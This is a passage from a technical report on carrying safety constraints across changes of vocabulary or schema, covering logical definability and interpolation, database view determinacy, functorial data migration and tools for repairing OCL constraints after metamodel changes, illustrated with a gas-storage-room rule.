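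If the possible worlds form a finite list, a program can compute the guard by grouping the worlds by output and accepting a group only if every world in it passes. Adding worlds to the list can only remove acceptances, so an engineer who is unsure whether an old state could occur can include it, at the risk of more refusals. A refusal does not show that the action was unacceptable, because some worlds in the group may pass while others fail, and an operator's display should make that clear.

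Alglave and Cousot also ask how few services would be enough for perfect decisions. Deciding whether at most *k* services are enough is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. Choosing the fewest old variables to keep beside the merged ones is difficult in the same way, though a program can try every combination when there are only a handful of candidates.

### Implicit and explicit definitions

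Logic has a general version of the test, which uses a single theory combining the old vocabulary, the new vocabulary and the recorded relation between them. The old predicate is explicitly definable if the theory proves it equivalent to some formula in the new vocabulary. It is implicitly definable if any two models of the theory that agree on all the new terms also agree on the predicate.

An explicit definition makes a predicate implicitly definable, meaning that any two models that agree on the new terms also agree on the predicate. Two models that agree on the new terms but disagree on the predicate therefore rule out any translation. This test is called Padoa's method. In ten Cate and Comer's example, "tallest" is definable from "taller than", since the tallest person is the one nobody is taller than. "Taller than" is not definable from "tallest", because if the two shorter people in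 a group of three swap heights, the same person is still the tallest but "taller than" has changed. Similarly, for the averaged zones, the readings (40, 40) and (10, 70) have the same average but disagree on the old predicate.

Conversely, Beth's definability theorem shows that in first-order logic, where "for all" and "there exists" range over individual objects, every implicitly definable predicate also has an explicit definition. So if no translation exists, some pair of models agrees on the new variables but disagrees on the old predicate.

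Benedikt explains how to get the translation itself from a proof. Write the theory twice, putting a prime on the old terms in the second copy and sharing the new terms. Then try to prove that the old predicate implies its primed copy. For the two gases, the premises are `gas = gas_A + gas_B` and `gas ≤ 50`, and the goal is that if `gas′ = gas_A + gas_B`, then `gas′ ≤ 50`. By Craig's interpolation theorem of 1957, some intermediate statement follows from the premises, implies the goal, and uses only the shared terms. Here it is `gas_A + gas_B ≤ 50`, which is the translation. Given a proof in a suitable format, an algorithm can extract such a statement in time polynomial in the proof's size. (Several exact translations may exist, and they can differ on states that the old model ruled out.)

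Many practical cases don't need anything this general. The storage room's rules involve only sums and comparisons of real numbers, and a solver can answer questions about these definitively. The engineer would ask it to find two pairs of readings with the same average, where one pair satisfies the old predicate and the other doesn't.

If a model has only true-or-false variables, the test always finishes too, and so does the search for the best approximations. Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter (2025), in *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic*, show how to compute both. Putting "for some values of the dropped variables" in front of the old predicate gives the tightest over-approximation, and "for all values" gives the tightest under-approximation. A program then removes the dropped variables by substituting true and false for each. The formula can grow exponentially with the number of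 dropped variables. Other methods often do better, but as of 2025 none was guaranteed to avoid exponential growth.

In first-order logic, a best approximation may not exist. Suppose the old statement was that some objects are ordered with no first or last member, and the new vocabulary has no term for the ordering. The old statement still implies that there are at least two objects, at least three, and so on without end. Ten Cate and Comer show that no single sentence in the new vocabulary both follows from the old statement and implies all of these. Any over-approximation can therefore be tightened, so an automatic tool would need a rule for when to stop.

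### Where Beth's theorem fails

Beth's theorem depends on allowing infinite structures. If only finite structures count, the new vocabulary can determine a predicate that no first-order formula in that vocabulary expresses. An example from ten Cate and Comer uses trees in which every non-leaf node has two children and all leaves are equally far from the root. The predicate is true when that distance is even. If the nodes are ordered, each pair of children has a first and a second, and a formula can test whether the distance is even by using a path from the root that alternates between first and second children. Every ordering gives the same answer. Without an ordering, no first-order formula about the tree's edges and descendants expresses the predicate for all such trees.

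This affects specifications that must cover systems of any size, such as a rule for every possible network of pipes. A program can still evaluate the old predicate on a given tree by picking an arbitrary ordering, so no information is missing, but the specification language can't express the predicate. *Logic for Unambiguous Context-Free Languages* (2016) recounts that Kolaitis responded to this failure by defining a logic built on implicitly defined queries. The problem doesn't arise if the model has one fixed, finite list of states, because a program can group the states by their new values and write the translation as a table.

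### Whether stored views determine a query

Database researchers know the same question as view determinacy. A view is the result of a query on underlying tables, which users may be unable to read directly. A set of views determines a new query if any two databases with the same views give the same answer to it. In Benedikt's example, a university hides its staff table but publishes two views, one giving professors' last names and departments, the other giving students with their advisors' last names. Users can look up the last name of a student's advisor, but they can't reliably list the students whose advisor is a historian, because a historian and a chemist could share a last name and the views omit the identity numbers that would distinguish them. In machine learning, *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining* (2026) proves that its notion of an identifiable query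 coincides with determinacy, with a formal check in the proof language Lean.

No algorithm can carry out this test in general, even for conjunctive queries, which use only "and" and "there exists" (for example, to find every student who has an advisor in history). *The Hunt for a Red Spider* (Gogacz and Marcinkowski, 2015) proves that determinacy is undecidable when the views and the query are all conjunctive and databases may be infinite. Gogacz and Marcinkowski proved the same for finite databases in 2016, a result cited in *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* (2024). Determinacy is also undecidable for queries about paths through a graph, which resemble statements about a system's possible histories. *The First Order Truth behind Undecidability of Regular Path Queries Determinacy* (Głuch, Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja, 2018) shows that this holds even for finite unions of conjunctive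 path queries.

These results rule out a single procedure that always finishes with the right answer, but some restricted cases can still be automated. *A Decidable Case of Query Determinacy* covers one in which the views only select rows and drop columns. *Determinacy of Real Conjunctive Queries. The Boolean Case* (2021) notes another, in which the new query and all the views are unions of conjunctive queries and each view returns a single column.

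Outside these cases, a tool can run two searches side by side, one for a proof of determinacy and one for a pair of finite databases that refutes it. Each search will eventually succeed if the proof or pair it is looking for exists. Both will run forever if all finite pairs agree but some infinite pair does not. The tool therefore needs a time limit, after which the engineer can fall back on an approximation. The engineer only has to prove that the under-approximation implies the old predicate, or that the old predicate implies the over-approximation, and can do this without settling determinacy.

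A failed search for a translation can also be misleading. Gogacz and Marcinkowski recount that a 1995 paper gave an algorithm for deciding whether a conjunctive query can be rewritten as another conjunctive query over the views. Researchers were slow to notice that this question differs from determinacy. Segoufin and Vianu published a proof in 2005 that the two were equivalent, then found a mistake in it with Nash. In 2007 the three gave a counterexample in which the views determine the query but no conjunctive rewriting exists. A tool that searches only for translations in a simple language could thus report that none exists when a richer language has one, and an engineer who relied on that result would accept a stricter rule than necessary. Before settling for an approximation, the engineer can have the tool search for two conflicting states like (40, 40) and (10, 70).

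## Carrying predicates along a map between database schemas

An interpretation map such as `gas_A + gas_B` turns each new state into an old one. A larger world model may keep its state in a database of linked tables, such as cylinders, readings and people, and a revision may split some tables and merge others. *Functorial Data Migration* (Spivak, 2010) shows that a single map from the old tables and columns to the new ones defines three ways of moving data between the two versions. One gives an exact translation of old rules. The other two carry old records into the new tables, and either can change whether those records satisfy a safety rule.

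### Schemas, instances and maps

A schema describes a database's tables and columns but contains no rows. Spivak draws it as a graph, in which each table is a point and each column is an arrow to the table that its cells refer to. A column of numbers or names points to a one-column table of possible values. A schema can also contain equations, which state that two paths of arrows always lead to the same row. In one of Spivak's examples, a company's schema requires employees to be in the same department as their manager. An instance fills the schema with rows so that every cell refers to a row of the right table and every equation holds.

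A schema map *F* sends each old table to a new table and each old column to a path of new columns. If an old column goes from table *A* to table *B*, its path must go from *F*(*A*) to *F*(*B*). The old equations must also still hold after they are translated by *F*. Mathematicians call such a map a functor.

Suppose the storage room's database undergoes two changes. The old `Cylinder` table gives each cylinder's gas and the safe limit for that gas. The modeller splits it, so that a new `Gas` table holds the names and limits, and each cylinder has a link called `contains` to a row of that table. The old tables `North` and `South` each list times and gas levels. The modeller merges them into one `Reading` table with a time and two levels. The map is then:

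| Old | New |
|---|---|
| `Cylinder` | `Cylinder` |
| `Cylinder.gas` | `Cylinder.contains.name` |
| `Cylinder.limit` | `Cylinder.contains.limit` |
| `North` and `South` | `Reading` |
| `North.time` and `South.time` | `Reading.time` |
| `North.ppm` | `Reading.north` |
| `South.ppm` | `Reading.south` |

The split fits this format only because the `contains` link completes a path from a cylinder to its limit. The modeller maps `Cylinder.limit` to that path.

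### Delta: reading new data through the old schema

The first operation, Delta (written Δ with the map as a subscript, Δ_*F*), runs backwards along the map, from new data to old. To fill an old table, a program takes the rows of the corresponding new table and fills each column by following the path that *F* gives. Suppose the new database contains these rows:

| New table | Row | Contents |
|---|---|---|
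| `Gas` | g1 | gas A, limit 50 |
| `Gas` | g2 | gas B, limit 20 |
| `Cylinder` | c1 | contains g1 |
| `Cylinder` | c2 | contains g1 |
| `Cylinder` | c3 | contains g2 |
| `Reading` | r1 | 09:00, north 40, south 30 |
| `Reading` | r2 | 10:00, north 80, south 10 |

Delta gives this view of them:

| Old table | Row | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `Cylinder` | c1 | gas A, limit 50 |
| `Cylinder` | c2 | gas A, limit 50 |
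| `Cylinder` | c3 | gas B, limit 20 |
| `North` | r1 | 09:00, 40 ppm |
| `North` | r2 | 10:00, 80 ppm |
| `South` | r1 | 09:00, 30 ppm |
| `South` | r2 | 10:00, 10 ppm |

Delta translates a whole database in the way an interpretation map translates a state. Suppose an old rule limits every reading in `North` and `South` to 50 ppm. An engineer can apply the rule unchanged to the view, or replace each old column in the rule with its path, so that it limits `Reading.north` and `Reading.south` to 50 ppm. Both methods give the same result on every new database. Here the rule fails because of the 80 ppm value at 10:00.

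### Sigma and Pi: moving old data into the new schema

An engineer who wants to test a new rule on last year's logs needs to go the other way, from old data to new. Suppose the old database lists the same three cylinders and has these readings:

| Old table | Row | Time | ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| `North` | n1 | 09:00 | 40 |
| `North` | n2 | 10:00 | 80 |
| `South` | s1 | 09:00 | 30 |
| `South` | s2 | 11:00 | 20 |

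Neither sensor has a full record, and the new `Reading` table has no room for half a reading. Sigma (Σ_*F*) keeps every old row and adds placeholders for the missing values:

| `Reading` | Time | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 09:00 | 40 | n1.south |
| n2 | 10:00 | 80 | n2.south |
| s1 | 09:00 | s1.north | 30 |
| s2 | 11:00 | s2.north | 20 |

Someone can later replace a placeholder with a real value, or record that two placeholders stand for the same unknown value. There are two rows for 09:00 because the old schema has no rule that readings with the same time belong together. Sigma also creates a `Gas` row for each cylinder, so gas A appears twice. If someone corrects its limit in only one row, the cylinder linked to the other row will still have the old limit.

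Pi (Π_*F*) instead joins old rows that agree on the columns they share. The only time in both logs is 09:00, so the new table gets one row, with 40 ppm in the north and 30 ppm in the south. The 80 ppm reading at 10:00 has no match, so Pi drops it. Testing the 50 ppm rule on this table would find no violation, even though the old log contains one.

For the `Gas` table, Pi pairs every name in the old list of names with every limit in the old list of limits. This gives four rows, including gas B with a limit of 50. The cylinders still link to the correct rows, so a rule about cylinders works as before. But a rule about all rows of `Gas` would also apply to combinations that nobody recorded.

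### What the three operations guarantee

To compare instances of the same schema, Spivak uses homomorphisms. A homomorphism sends each row of one instance to a row of the same table in the other, and preserves all links between rows. The three operations form a chain of what mathematicians call adjunctions:

Σ_*F* ⊣ Δ_*F* ⊣ Π_*F*

For any old instance *I* and new instance *J*, this means:

- homomorphisms Σ_*F*(*I*) → *J* correspond one-to-one to homomorphisms *I* → Δ_*F*(*J*);
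- homomorphisms Δ_*F*(*J*) → *I* correspond one-to-one to homomorphisms *J* → Π_*F*(*I*).

The first correspondence pairs each way of fitting the output of Sigma into a new database with exactly one way of fitting the old data into that database's old view, so Sigma adds no more than the old data and the map require. The second pairs each way of fitting a new database's old view into the old data with exactly one way of fitting that database into the output of Pi.

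Suppose a program moves old data into the new schema with Sigma or Pi, then reads it back with Delta. With Sigma, every old row has a counterpart in the result, but there may be extra rows, and two old rows may share a counterpart. With Pi, every row in the result traces back to an old row, but some old rows may be missing. In the storage room, two north readings become four after the round trip through Sigma and one after the round trip through Pi.

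Spivak notes that round trips in both directions leave all data unchanged only if *F* is an equivalence, meaning roughly that both schemas can express the same information. In his example, he links two old tables in both directions and declares the links inverse to each other. If the room's old schema had linked each north reading to exactly one south reading at the same time, and vice versa, Sigma would have filled the `Reading` table without placeholders. But the logs above would have violated that schema, because the readings at 10:00 and 11:00 have no partners.

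After a merge, the tightest over-approximation of a predicate *P* corresponds to Sigma, because it implies a new predicate *Q* exactly when *P* implies *Q* translated back to old states. The tightest under-approximation corresponds to Pi.

### Counting an amphibian once

An equation in the new schema can make Sigma merge rows that describe the same thing. Suppose a zoo keeps a table of land animals, with a lion and a frog, and a table of water animals, with a fish and a frog. A third table, of amphibians, has one row that links to both frogs. The new schema adds an `Animal` table, with links to it from the land and water tables. Without an equation, Sigma puts four rows in `Animal`. If the modeller adds an equation requiring each amphibian to lead to the same animal through the land table as through the water table, Sigma merges the two frogs, leaving three rows.

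In *Algebraic Data Integration*, Schultz and Wisnesky (2015) describe this kind of step as the mirror image of a join. A join pairs up rows and keeps the pairs that match, whereas this step puts all the rows together and merges those that match. Schultz and Wisnesky suggest that standard relational algebra lacks such an operator.

A safety rule that limits the number of people in a room depends on correct merging. If a camera and a badge reader each keep a table of people, Sigma will count a person who appears in both tables as two people unless a third table matches the two rows. Double counting makes an upper limit stricter, but it could also let one person satisfy a rule that requires two people to be present during dangerous work.

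### Constraints and queries as lifting problems

Database constraints often take the form "wherever you find this, you must also find that". In *Database Queries and Constraints via Lifting Problems*, Spivak (2012) represents a constraint as two patterns and a map from the first to the second. An instance satisfies the constraint if every match for the first pattern extends to a match for the second. Topologists call the search for such an extension a lifting problem. For the rule that every north reading has a south reading at the same time, the first pattern is a north reading, and the second is a north and a south reading that share a time. The old logs violate this rule because n2 has no south reading at the same time.

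Numerical limits also fit this form if the schema has a table, such as `Safe`, that lists the values up to 50 and links each to the general list of values. The first pattern is a north reading and its value, and the second adds a row of `Safe` that links to the same value. Spivak gives a general way to change a constraint from "at least one" extension to "at most one". The first pattern becomes two copies of the extension that share their starting rows, and the constraint is that the copies must coincide.

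A query has the same two patterns, but the engineer ties the first to particular rows. In Spivak's main example, someone met a couple, Bob and Sue, at a party and wants to find their last names. The person remembers that Bob works at MIT, Sue works in finance, and both live in Cambridge. The full pattern has fourteen points. Six are known, and each way of filling in the other eight is an answer.

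Spivak proves that, under Delta, a query on the old view has the same answers as the translated query on the new database. His proof is for queries, but the argument also applies to constraints because, for both patterns, it pairs every match in the view with a match in the new database. The old view therefore satisfies a constraint if and only if the new database satisfies the translated constraint.

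An exact translation can still be useless. The rule that every north reading has a south reading at the same time becomes a rule that every row of `Reading` shares its time with some row of `Reading`. The new rule is always true, because each row shares its time with itself. The old rule would have detected a failed south sensor, but in the new table someone has to enter a value for the south zone even when the sensor has failed. The change record should specify which value to enter.

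If a query finds a row in the old data, the translated query finds the corresponding row in the output of Sigma and in any new database that the output maps into. For example, a search for north readings above 50 ppm would still find the one at 10:00. However, a constraint that the old data satisfies can fail after Sigma. If n1 had been the only north reading, the old data would have satisfied the rule that north readings are in `Safe`. But Sigma gives the row from s1 a placeholder for its north value, and the placeholder isn't in `Safe`, so the translated rule would fail.

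The same argument does not work for Pi. To carry a query forward, Spivak needs a homomorphism that maps each row of the old data to a row of the new data viewed through the old schema. Sigma supplies one, but Pi supplies one in the opposite direction. An engineer cannot query the new database about row n2, for example, because Pi has dropped it. Spivak shows that each table in Pi's output is the set of answers to a query on the old data, but he notes that this doesn't relate other queries on the two databases.

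Lifting constraints cannot express some safety rules. They cannot declare that one table is the union of two others, which an engineer would need for "everyone in the room is either staff or an escorted visitor", or that one set of rows is the complement of another, as in "visitors are all the people who are not staff".

### Numbers and sums

In the original theory, values are rows in a table, and only the links between rows matter. Schultz and Wisnesky show that a table of people called Alice, Bob and Sue then counts as equivalent to one with Amy, Bill and Susan. By the same reasoning, a gas log would count as equivalent to a copy in which every 80 had become 45, provided that 45 did not already appear in it. A rule with a limit of 50 would then be unusable, because one log could satisfy it while the other violated it.

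Schultz and Wisnesky solve the problem by adding a "type-side", a fixed set of data types and functions whose values every homomorphism must preserve. Their schemas are sets of equations, and a schema map translates one set into another. An engineer can therefore map the old column `gas` to the expression `gas_A + gas_B`. A plain graph of tables can express this only if it includes a column for the sum.

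Their instances are also sets of equations, which can contradict each other. If Sigma merges two rows with readings of 40 and 80, the resulting equations imply that 40 = 80. This contradiction is useful because it exposes an error, either in the equation identifying the two rows or in one of the readings.

Schultz and Wisnesky implemented the method in an open-source tool, AQL, now called CQL. The method moves data in ways that respect the new schema's equations, so programs do not have to recheck those equations on the migrated data. If a schema may contain more expressive constraints, such as the conditional rule "if two cylinders have the same serial number, they are the same cylinder", Pi is not guaranteed to exist.

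Catlab, a library for the Julia programming language, also implements data migration of this kind, and CatColab, the Topos Institute's online tool for building models, uses related mathematics. Spivak's examples include company departments, e-mails and the couple from the party, so a safety engineer has to work out how to write a safety rule in this form.

### Where the method stops

The modeller has to supply *F*, and a program can check only its form. If both reading tables map to `Reading`, then `North.ppm` and `South.ppm` can each map to either the north or the south level. This gives four valid maps, only one of which is right. One wrong map swaps the zones. Another sends both columns to the north level, so the translated rule places no limit on the south. All the guarantees above also hold for the wrong maps.

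Some changes cannot be expressed as a single map. When badges replace motion, for example, the old `occupied` column has no counterpart among the new columns. Spivak models the evolution of a schema as a zigzag of maps, which can run in either direction. For the storage room, the modeller could define a third schema with columns for both motion and badges, and map the old and new schemas into it. Sigma would then carry the old log into the combined schema, and Delta would carry the result from there to the new schema, but every entry in the badge column would be a placeholder.

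The output can also be infinite. A specification that begins with "always" is about sequences of states, so a modeller might add a link called `next` from each moment in the log to the following one. Because the schema requires every moment to have a next moment, Sigma creates an endless series of placeholder moments from a single row. If the old table has at least two rows, Pi creates even more rows, one for every infinite sequence of old rows. The modeller could avoid this by ending the log with a final moment whose `next` link points to itself.

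### PRISM++ and rewriting by operators

Database engineers have also developed tools that describe a revision as a series of small steps. PRISM (2008) and its successor PRISM++ give the user operators that each make one change to the tables, such as merging two of them. *Living in Parallel Realities* (2016) called PRISM apparently the most advanced tool of its type. PRISM++ added support for changing integrity constraints (the conditions a database enforces on its contents) and for rewriting the updates that old programs make.

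For the storage room, an engineer would use one operator to merge `North` and `South`, and a separate constraint operator to require, for example, one reading per minute. PRISM++ works out how the merge affects the existing constraints and rewrites old queries and updates to match. If the engineer tightens a constraint, some previously acceptable updates will fail. If an old program recorded two readings in the same minute, the second would be rejected.

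*Synthesizing Database Programs for Schema Refactoring* (2019) notes that PRISM++'s rewriting works only with invertible operators. Replacing the zone readings with their average is not invertible. Joining `North` and `South` by time is invertible only if every reading has a partner, the same condition Spivak's method needs for exact round trips. When a change loses information, PRISM++ cannot do the rewriting, whereas Sigma and Pi still give a result, which the engineer then has to inspect for placeholders and missing rows.

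The evaluation of PRISM++ used the histories of 15 scientific databases and web systems, with almost 2,000 schema changes over more than 100 combined years. This is good evidence that the operators suit ordinary database work. It is weaker evidence about safety rules, because for a website it may be enough that programs still run after a change, while a safety rule also has to keep its meaning.

*Synthesizing Database Programs for Schema Refactoring* presents a method that takes the old program and the two schemas and searches for a new program equivalent to the old one. The user does not have to describe the change with operators, but this also means that nobody has to state how the old terms relate to the new ones.

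Other tools keep the old schema in use beside the new one. InVerDa, the system in *Living in Parallel Realities*, builds on PRISM++ and uses operators that work in both directions, so data entered through either version appears in the other. Each operator automatically generates the code that connects the versions. According to *Evolution Language Framework for Persistent Objects* (2025), engineers otherwise have to write and maintain this code by hand, and keeping several versions consistent is difficult and error-prone.

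This would allow a safety engineer to run a trial period. The old alarm could go on reading `North` and `South` while the new controller used `Reading`, and any disagreement between the old and new rules would show up in live data. For `occupied`, whose old and new values do not determine each other, the site would also have to keep the motion detector running.

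## Repairing constraints after a metamodel changes

Most of the database tools carry data and queries from one version to the next. In model-driven engineering, where developers describe software in models and generate code from them, researchers have also worked on repairing formal constraints. Their tools can restate a constraint automatically after some changes to its vocabulary, but other changes require a guess or a person's input.

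### Metamodels and OCL

A metamodel defines what the models in an engineering language may contain: the kinds of element, the features of each kind, and the permitted links between them. It corresponds to the vocabulary of a safety specification. A metamodel for buildings might state, for example, that each room has exactly one gas reading. Developers write conditions that don't fit in such a diagram in OCL, the Object Constraint Language. The storage room's rule would be

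`context Room inv: self.occupied implies self.gas <= 50`

Here `inv` is short for invariant, a condition that every room must satisfy. Developers also use OCL in transformations, programs that turn one model into another, to look up values and decide which elements to process.

### A catalogue of atomic changes

Kusel, Etzlstorfer and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Taxonomy of Metamodel Evolution Impacts on OCL Expressions*, set out to list every change that could affect an expression. They started from Ecore, a common language for writing metamodels. A developer can create or delete any kind of element that Ecore defines and alter any of that element's settings, such as its name or the number of values allowed. Any revision is a series of these atomic changes. The group's *Systematic Co-Evolution of OCL Expressions* (2015) lists 30 atomic changes and sorts the alterations into six groups,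 shown in the last six rows of this table.

| Change | Example | Breaks an expression | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating an element | Adding `gas_B` beside `gas` | Never | None |
| Deleting an element | Removing a field | Always | A person supplies it |
| Renaming | `id` becomes `name` | Always | Automatic |
| Moving | A field moves to a linked class | Always | Automatic |
| Relaxing | A room may have several gas readings instead of one | Sometimes | Automatic, but may lose information |
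| Restricting | A room may have only one reading instead of several | Sometimes | Mostly automatic |
| Constructive update | A field moves up to a more general class | Never | None |
| Destructive update | A number becomes a true-or-false value | Always | A person supplies it |

In this catalogue, an expression "breaks" if it no longer compiles, so the catalogue covers only failures that a compiler would report. Adding `gas_B` breaks nothing, because no old expression can have mentioned it. Allowing a room to have no gas reading is a relaxing change that also breaks nothing, although whoever wrote the rule never had to decide what should happen when a reading is missing. The catalogue has no entry for redefinitions that cause no compile error, such as that of `occupied`.

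The 2014 paper also distinguishes local from global effects. If a developer renames a feature of `Room` that `StorageRoom` inherits, expressions about `StorageRoom` break too. An engineer searching for affected rules therefore has to include subclasses.

Both papers focus on OCL in transformations and present their results as likely to apply to constraints too. The difference between transformations and constraints matters for safety, because odd-looking output may reveal a badly repaired transformation, but a badly repaired constraint may evaluate to "true" with no sign of an error.

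### Rebuilding the old vocabulary with helper functions

The example in the 2015 paper transforms class descriptions into database tables. One class has the `id` "Person" and belongs to the package "University". Its attributes are Id, FullName and Age, each with a type, and `persistent = 1` marks the class for storage. The transformation creates a table called `University.Person`, with one column per attribute. It makes the first attribute the key, the column that identifies each row.

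A revision then renames `id` to `name`, moves `type` into a class of its own, and deletes `package`. It also makes the list of attributes unordered and turns `persistent` into a true-or-false value. All five changes break the old transformation. Kusel and colleagues repair it with a "virtual view", a set of helper functions that rebuild the old vocabulary on top of the new one:

| Old term | What the helper returns | Source of the helper |
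|---|---|---|
| `id` | `self.name` | Automatic |
| `type` | `self.type.type` | Automatic |
| `attr` | `self.attr.asOrderedSet()` | Automatic |
| `persistent` | 1 if the new value is true, otherwise 0 | A person |
| `package` | An empty string | A person |

The helper for `type` follows the new link to the `Type` class and reads the value there. The helpers present new data in its old form, like an interpretation map or a schema map used with Delta. The original expressions need only empty brackets after each affected name, so `cl.id` becomes `cl.id()`, which calls the helper.

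Kusel and colleagues put their repairs in separate helpers instead of rewriting the original expressions directly, so that people could understand and maintain them. This would suit a safety specification, since an auditor could examine five short helpers instead of comparing every rule with its predecessor. However, ATL, the transformation language they used, allows helpers for features but not for whole classes. If a developer renames or deletes a class, a person or tool has to rewrite the expressions that mention it.

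The empty string is only one possible choice for `package`, and it changes the table's name to `.Person`. If a hospital package also contained a class called Person, both classes would now produce tables with the same name, even though every expression would compile.

### Where the automatic repairs guess

The helper for `attr` restores the old list's type but cannot restore its order if that has been lost. The transformation still uses the first attribute as the key, and that might now be Age, which cannot identify a person.

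Changing a single value to a collection is worse for safety. The old expression needs one value, so the automatic helper applies the OCL operation `any()`, which returns an arbitrary element. Suppose a storage room with a limit of 50 ppm gets a second gas sensor, and the two read 40 and 80 ppm. The repaired rule checks only one reading, so it accepts the room if `any()` returns 40 and rejects it if `any()` returns 80. It will never reject a room in which both readings are within the limit, but it may accept one in which only one is. The repair thus over-approximates the set of safe rooms, but a safety rule needs an under-approximation. An engineer would write `self.gas->forAll(g | g <= 50)`, which checks every reading.

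Kusel and colleagues are more cautious about list positions. If an expression selects the fifth element and the new metamodel allows only three, they leave the repair to a person, because a program could pick a valid position but could not determine whether it held the right element. The same argument applies to `any()`.

Deletions are ambiguous in another way. The group's *Consistent Co-Evolution of Models and Transformations* (2015) gives an example in which a developer deletes two classes, `Package` and `Type`. The information in `Package` is lost, but the information in `Type` moves into `Attribute`, so the second deletion is really a merge. An editor that records atomic changes logs both as "delete class". The developer has to correct the second entry in the change history before the tool can generate the right repair. As with the change records for biomedical ontologies, somebody who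 knows the reason for the change has to supply it.

The origin of a new class can also be ambiguous. Suppose a metamodel has a class `Person`, and a developer moves the visitors into a new class, `Visitor`. If the history records this as a split, the tool copies each transformation rule about `Person` so that one copy applies to `Visitor`. If the history records `Visitor` only as a new class, the tool has nothing to repair, and rules about `Person` no longer apply to visitors.

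Repairing constraints on split attributes requires a function that recombines the parts, such as one that joins two pieces of text or, in the storage room, adds `gas_A` and `gas_B`. Merged attributes require an inverse function that recovers the original values. The catalogue classifies merges as information-preserving, which is true only if such a function exists, and none exists when two zones are merged by averaging.

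### Tests that also need translating

A compiler can check that a repaired expression is well formed, but not that it still means the right thing. Regression tests compare behaviour before and after the change, so they work only if the behaviour should stay exactly the same. Kusel and colleagues therefore use PaMoMo, a visual language for stating what a transformation must achieve. Its patterns describe what must appear (positive) or must not appear (negative) in the output for a given input, with variables linking the input and output. For example, one pattern requires every attribute of a persistent class to have a column with the same name and type, in a table named after the package and the class.

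These patterns use the metamodel's vocabulary, so they stop working when the metamodel changes. Kusel and colleagues translate them with the same kind of tool that updates ordinary models, then use them to check the repaired transformation. If the revision deletes `package`, the tool deletes it from the patterns too. The variable for the package name then has no value on the input side and acts as a wildcard, so the pattern accepts any text before the dot. If the user chooses an empty string for the missing package, the pattern must use an empty string too.

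The check can therefore contain the same mistakes as the repair. In the storage room, a translated test might require `gas_A` to be at most 50 ppm whenever the room is occupied. A rule that makes the same substitution would pass, even though both omit gas B. A test provides independent evidence only if someone derives it from the intended meaning, or at least translates it separately from the rule.

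Patterns can also be wrong from the start. As published, the negative pattern for non-persistent classes forbids a table called `Person`. But the transformation adds the package name to the start of table names, so a table it created by mistake would be called `University.Person`, and the pattern would not detect it. This may just be a slip in a small example, but it shows how a check can pass without testing anything.

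### Offering the user several repairs

Khelladi, Bendraou and colleagues (2017) found in *A semi-automatic maintenance and co-evolution of OCL constraints with (meta)model evolution* that one metamodel change can require repairs with different meanings. The right repair depends on the change, the structure of the constraint and what the user intends. Their tool therefore proposes alternatives and lets the user choose. In six case studies, the results on average matched the user's intent syntactically in 92% of cases and semantically in 93%.

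These are good results for software maintenance. UML, the standard language for software diagrams, has more than 750 constraints, which few people would want to repair by hand. For a safety specification, the remaining 7% matters more. If each of 20 rules had an independent 93% chance of a correct repair, all 20 would be correct only about 23% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one misunderstood change can affect several rules, but the calculation shows why each rule still needs review even when the average is high.

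The consequences also depend on the kind of mismatch. If a rule has become too strict, it may stop a safe operation and somebody will probably complain, but a rule that has become too lax may go unnoticed until an accident. An average match rate counts both mismatches equally. Calculating it also requires knowing what the user intended. Researchers can establish this for a past revision, but an engineer making a new one has no known correct answer to compare against, and may not have thought about the intended meaning until the tool prompts them to.

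### Searching for a repair

Batot, Kessentini and colleagues (2017), in *Heuristic-based Recommendation for Metamodel–OCL Coevolution*, explain why a program cannot work out the intent from the two metamodels alone. Suppose the old constraints accept one model and reject another, and the two differ only in elements of a class that the developer then deletes. Both become the same new model, just as different pairs of zone readings can have the same average, and the metamodels don't determine whether to accept it. Some new models may also have no old counterpart, such as one made up entirely of elements from a newly added class.

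Their program therefore searches for plausible sets of constraints and recommends a few to the user. It uses a genetic algorithm, which starts from the old set and makes random edits, such as renaming an element, following an extra link or deleting part of a constraint. The algorithm also combines parts of different candidates, and it keeps those with the fewest edits, the fewest syntax errors and the least lost information. Each run examines 15,050 candidates.

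None of the three scores measures meaning. When the program renames an element, it gives priority to names that the revision has just added. After the split of `gas`, it could propose `gas_A <= 50`, which needs one edit, compiles, and loses nothing that still exists in the new metamodel. The program can't produce the correct translation, `gas_A + gas_B <= 50`, because none of its five kinds of edit can create a sum. Batot and colleagues intend to add more kinds of edit, but the shorter, wrong rule would still score better.

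Deletion also needs care. To remove a reference to a lost element, the program finds the smallest true-or-false statement around it and replaces that statement with a constant. It uses "false" if the statement was part of an "or", and "true" if it was part of an "and" or an "implies". If `gas` disappears from the storage room's rule, the result is

`self.occupied implies true`

This holds in every state, so the rule no longer restricts anything. If `occupied` disappears instead, the result is `true implies self.gas <= 50`, which is stricter than before because the limit applies at all times.

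In an example from the paper, deleting part of a constraint makes it much stricter. The constraint applies to a state machine, which describes a system as states and the transitions between them, and it says that no two transitions may have both the same starting state and the same trigger. If the program deletes the comparison of triggers, each state can have only one outgoing transition. A tool could determine whether a deletion weakens or tightens a rule by counting negations, as described earlier for approximations, and warn the user about deletions that weaken it.

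Batot and colleagues tested the program on three revisions, running it 30 times on each. They counted a constraint as repaired if the correct version appeared anywhere in the final candidate sets, which often numbered more than 50.

| Revision | Constraints affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Family structure, with renamings and deletions | 4 | All 4 in 25 of 30 runs |
| State machine, with a category field replaced by classes | 5 | All 5 in 17 of 30 runs |
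| Project management, with one class split into three | 6 | 4 of 6 in every run, and the other 2 never |

Random search over the same number of candidates did much worse, so the scores help. The split was the hardest case. More runs would not have found its two missing constraints, because they needed changes too complex for the available edits. As the program recommended more candidates, the number of correct constraints rose until about seven recommendations and then levelled off. Someone would still need to check those seven closely. One wrong candidate differed from the correct constraint only in having `events` instead of `event`, and the two names referred to different things.

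### Templates and missing constraints

*Supporting the Co-Evolution of Metamodels and Constraints through Incremental Constraint Management* (2013) takes another approach, storing a template for each family of constraints instead of repairing constraints one by one. According to Batot and colleagues, each template fixes the structure of a constraint, and a tool fills in the details as the metamodel changes. They object that the 11 published templates cannot cover every change.

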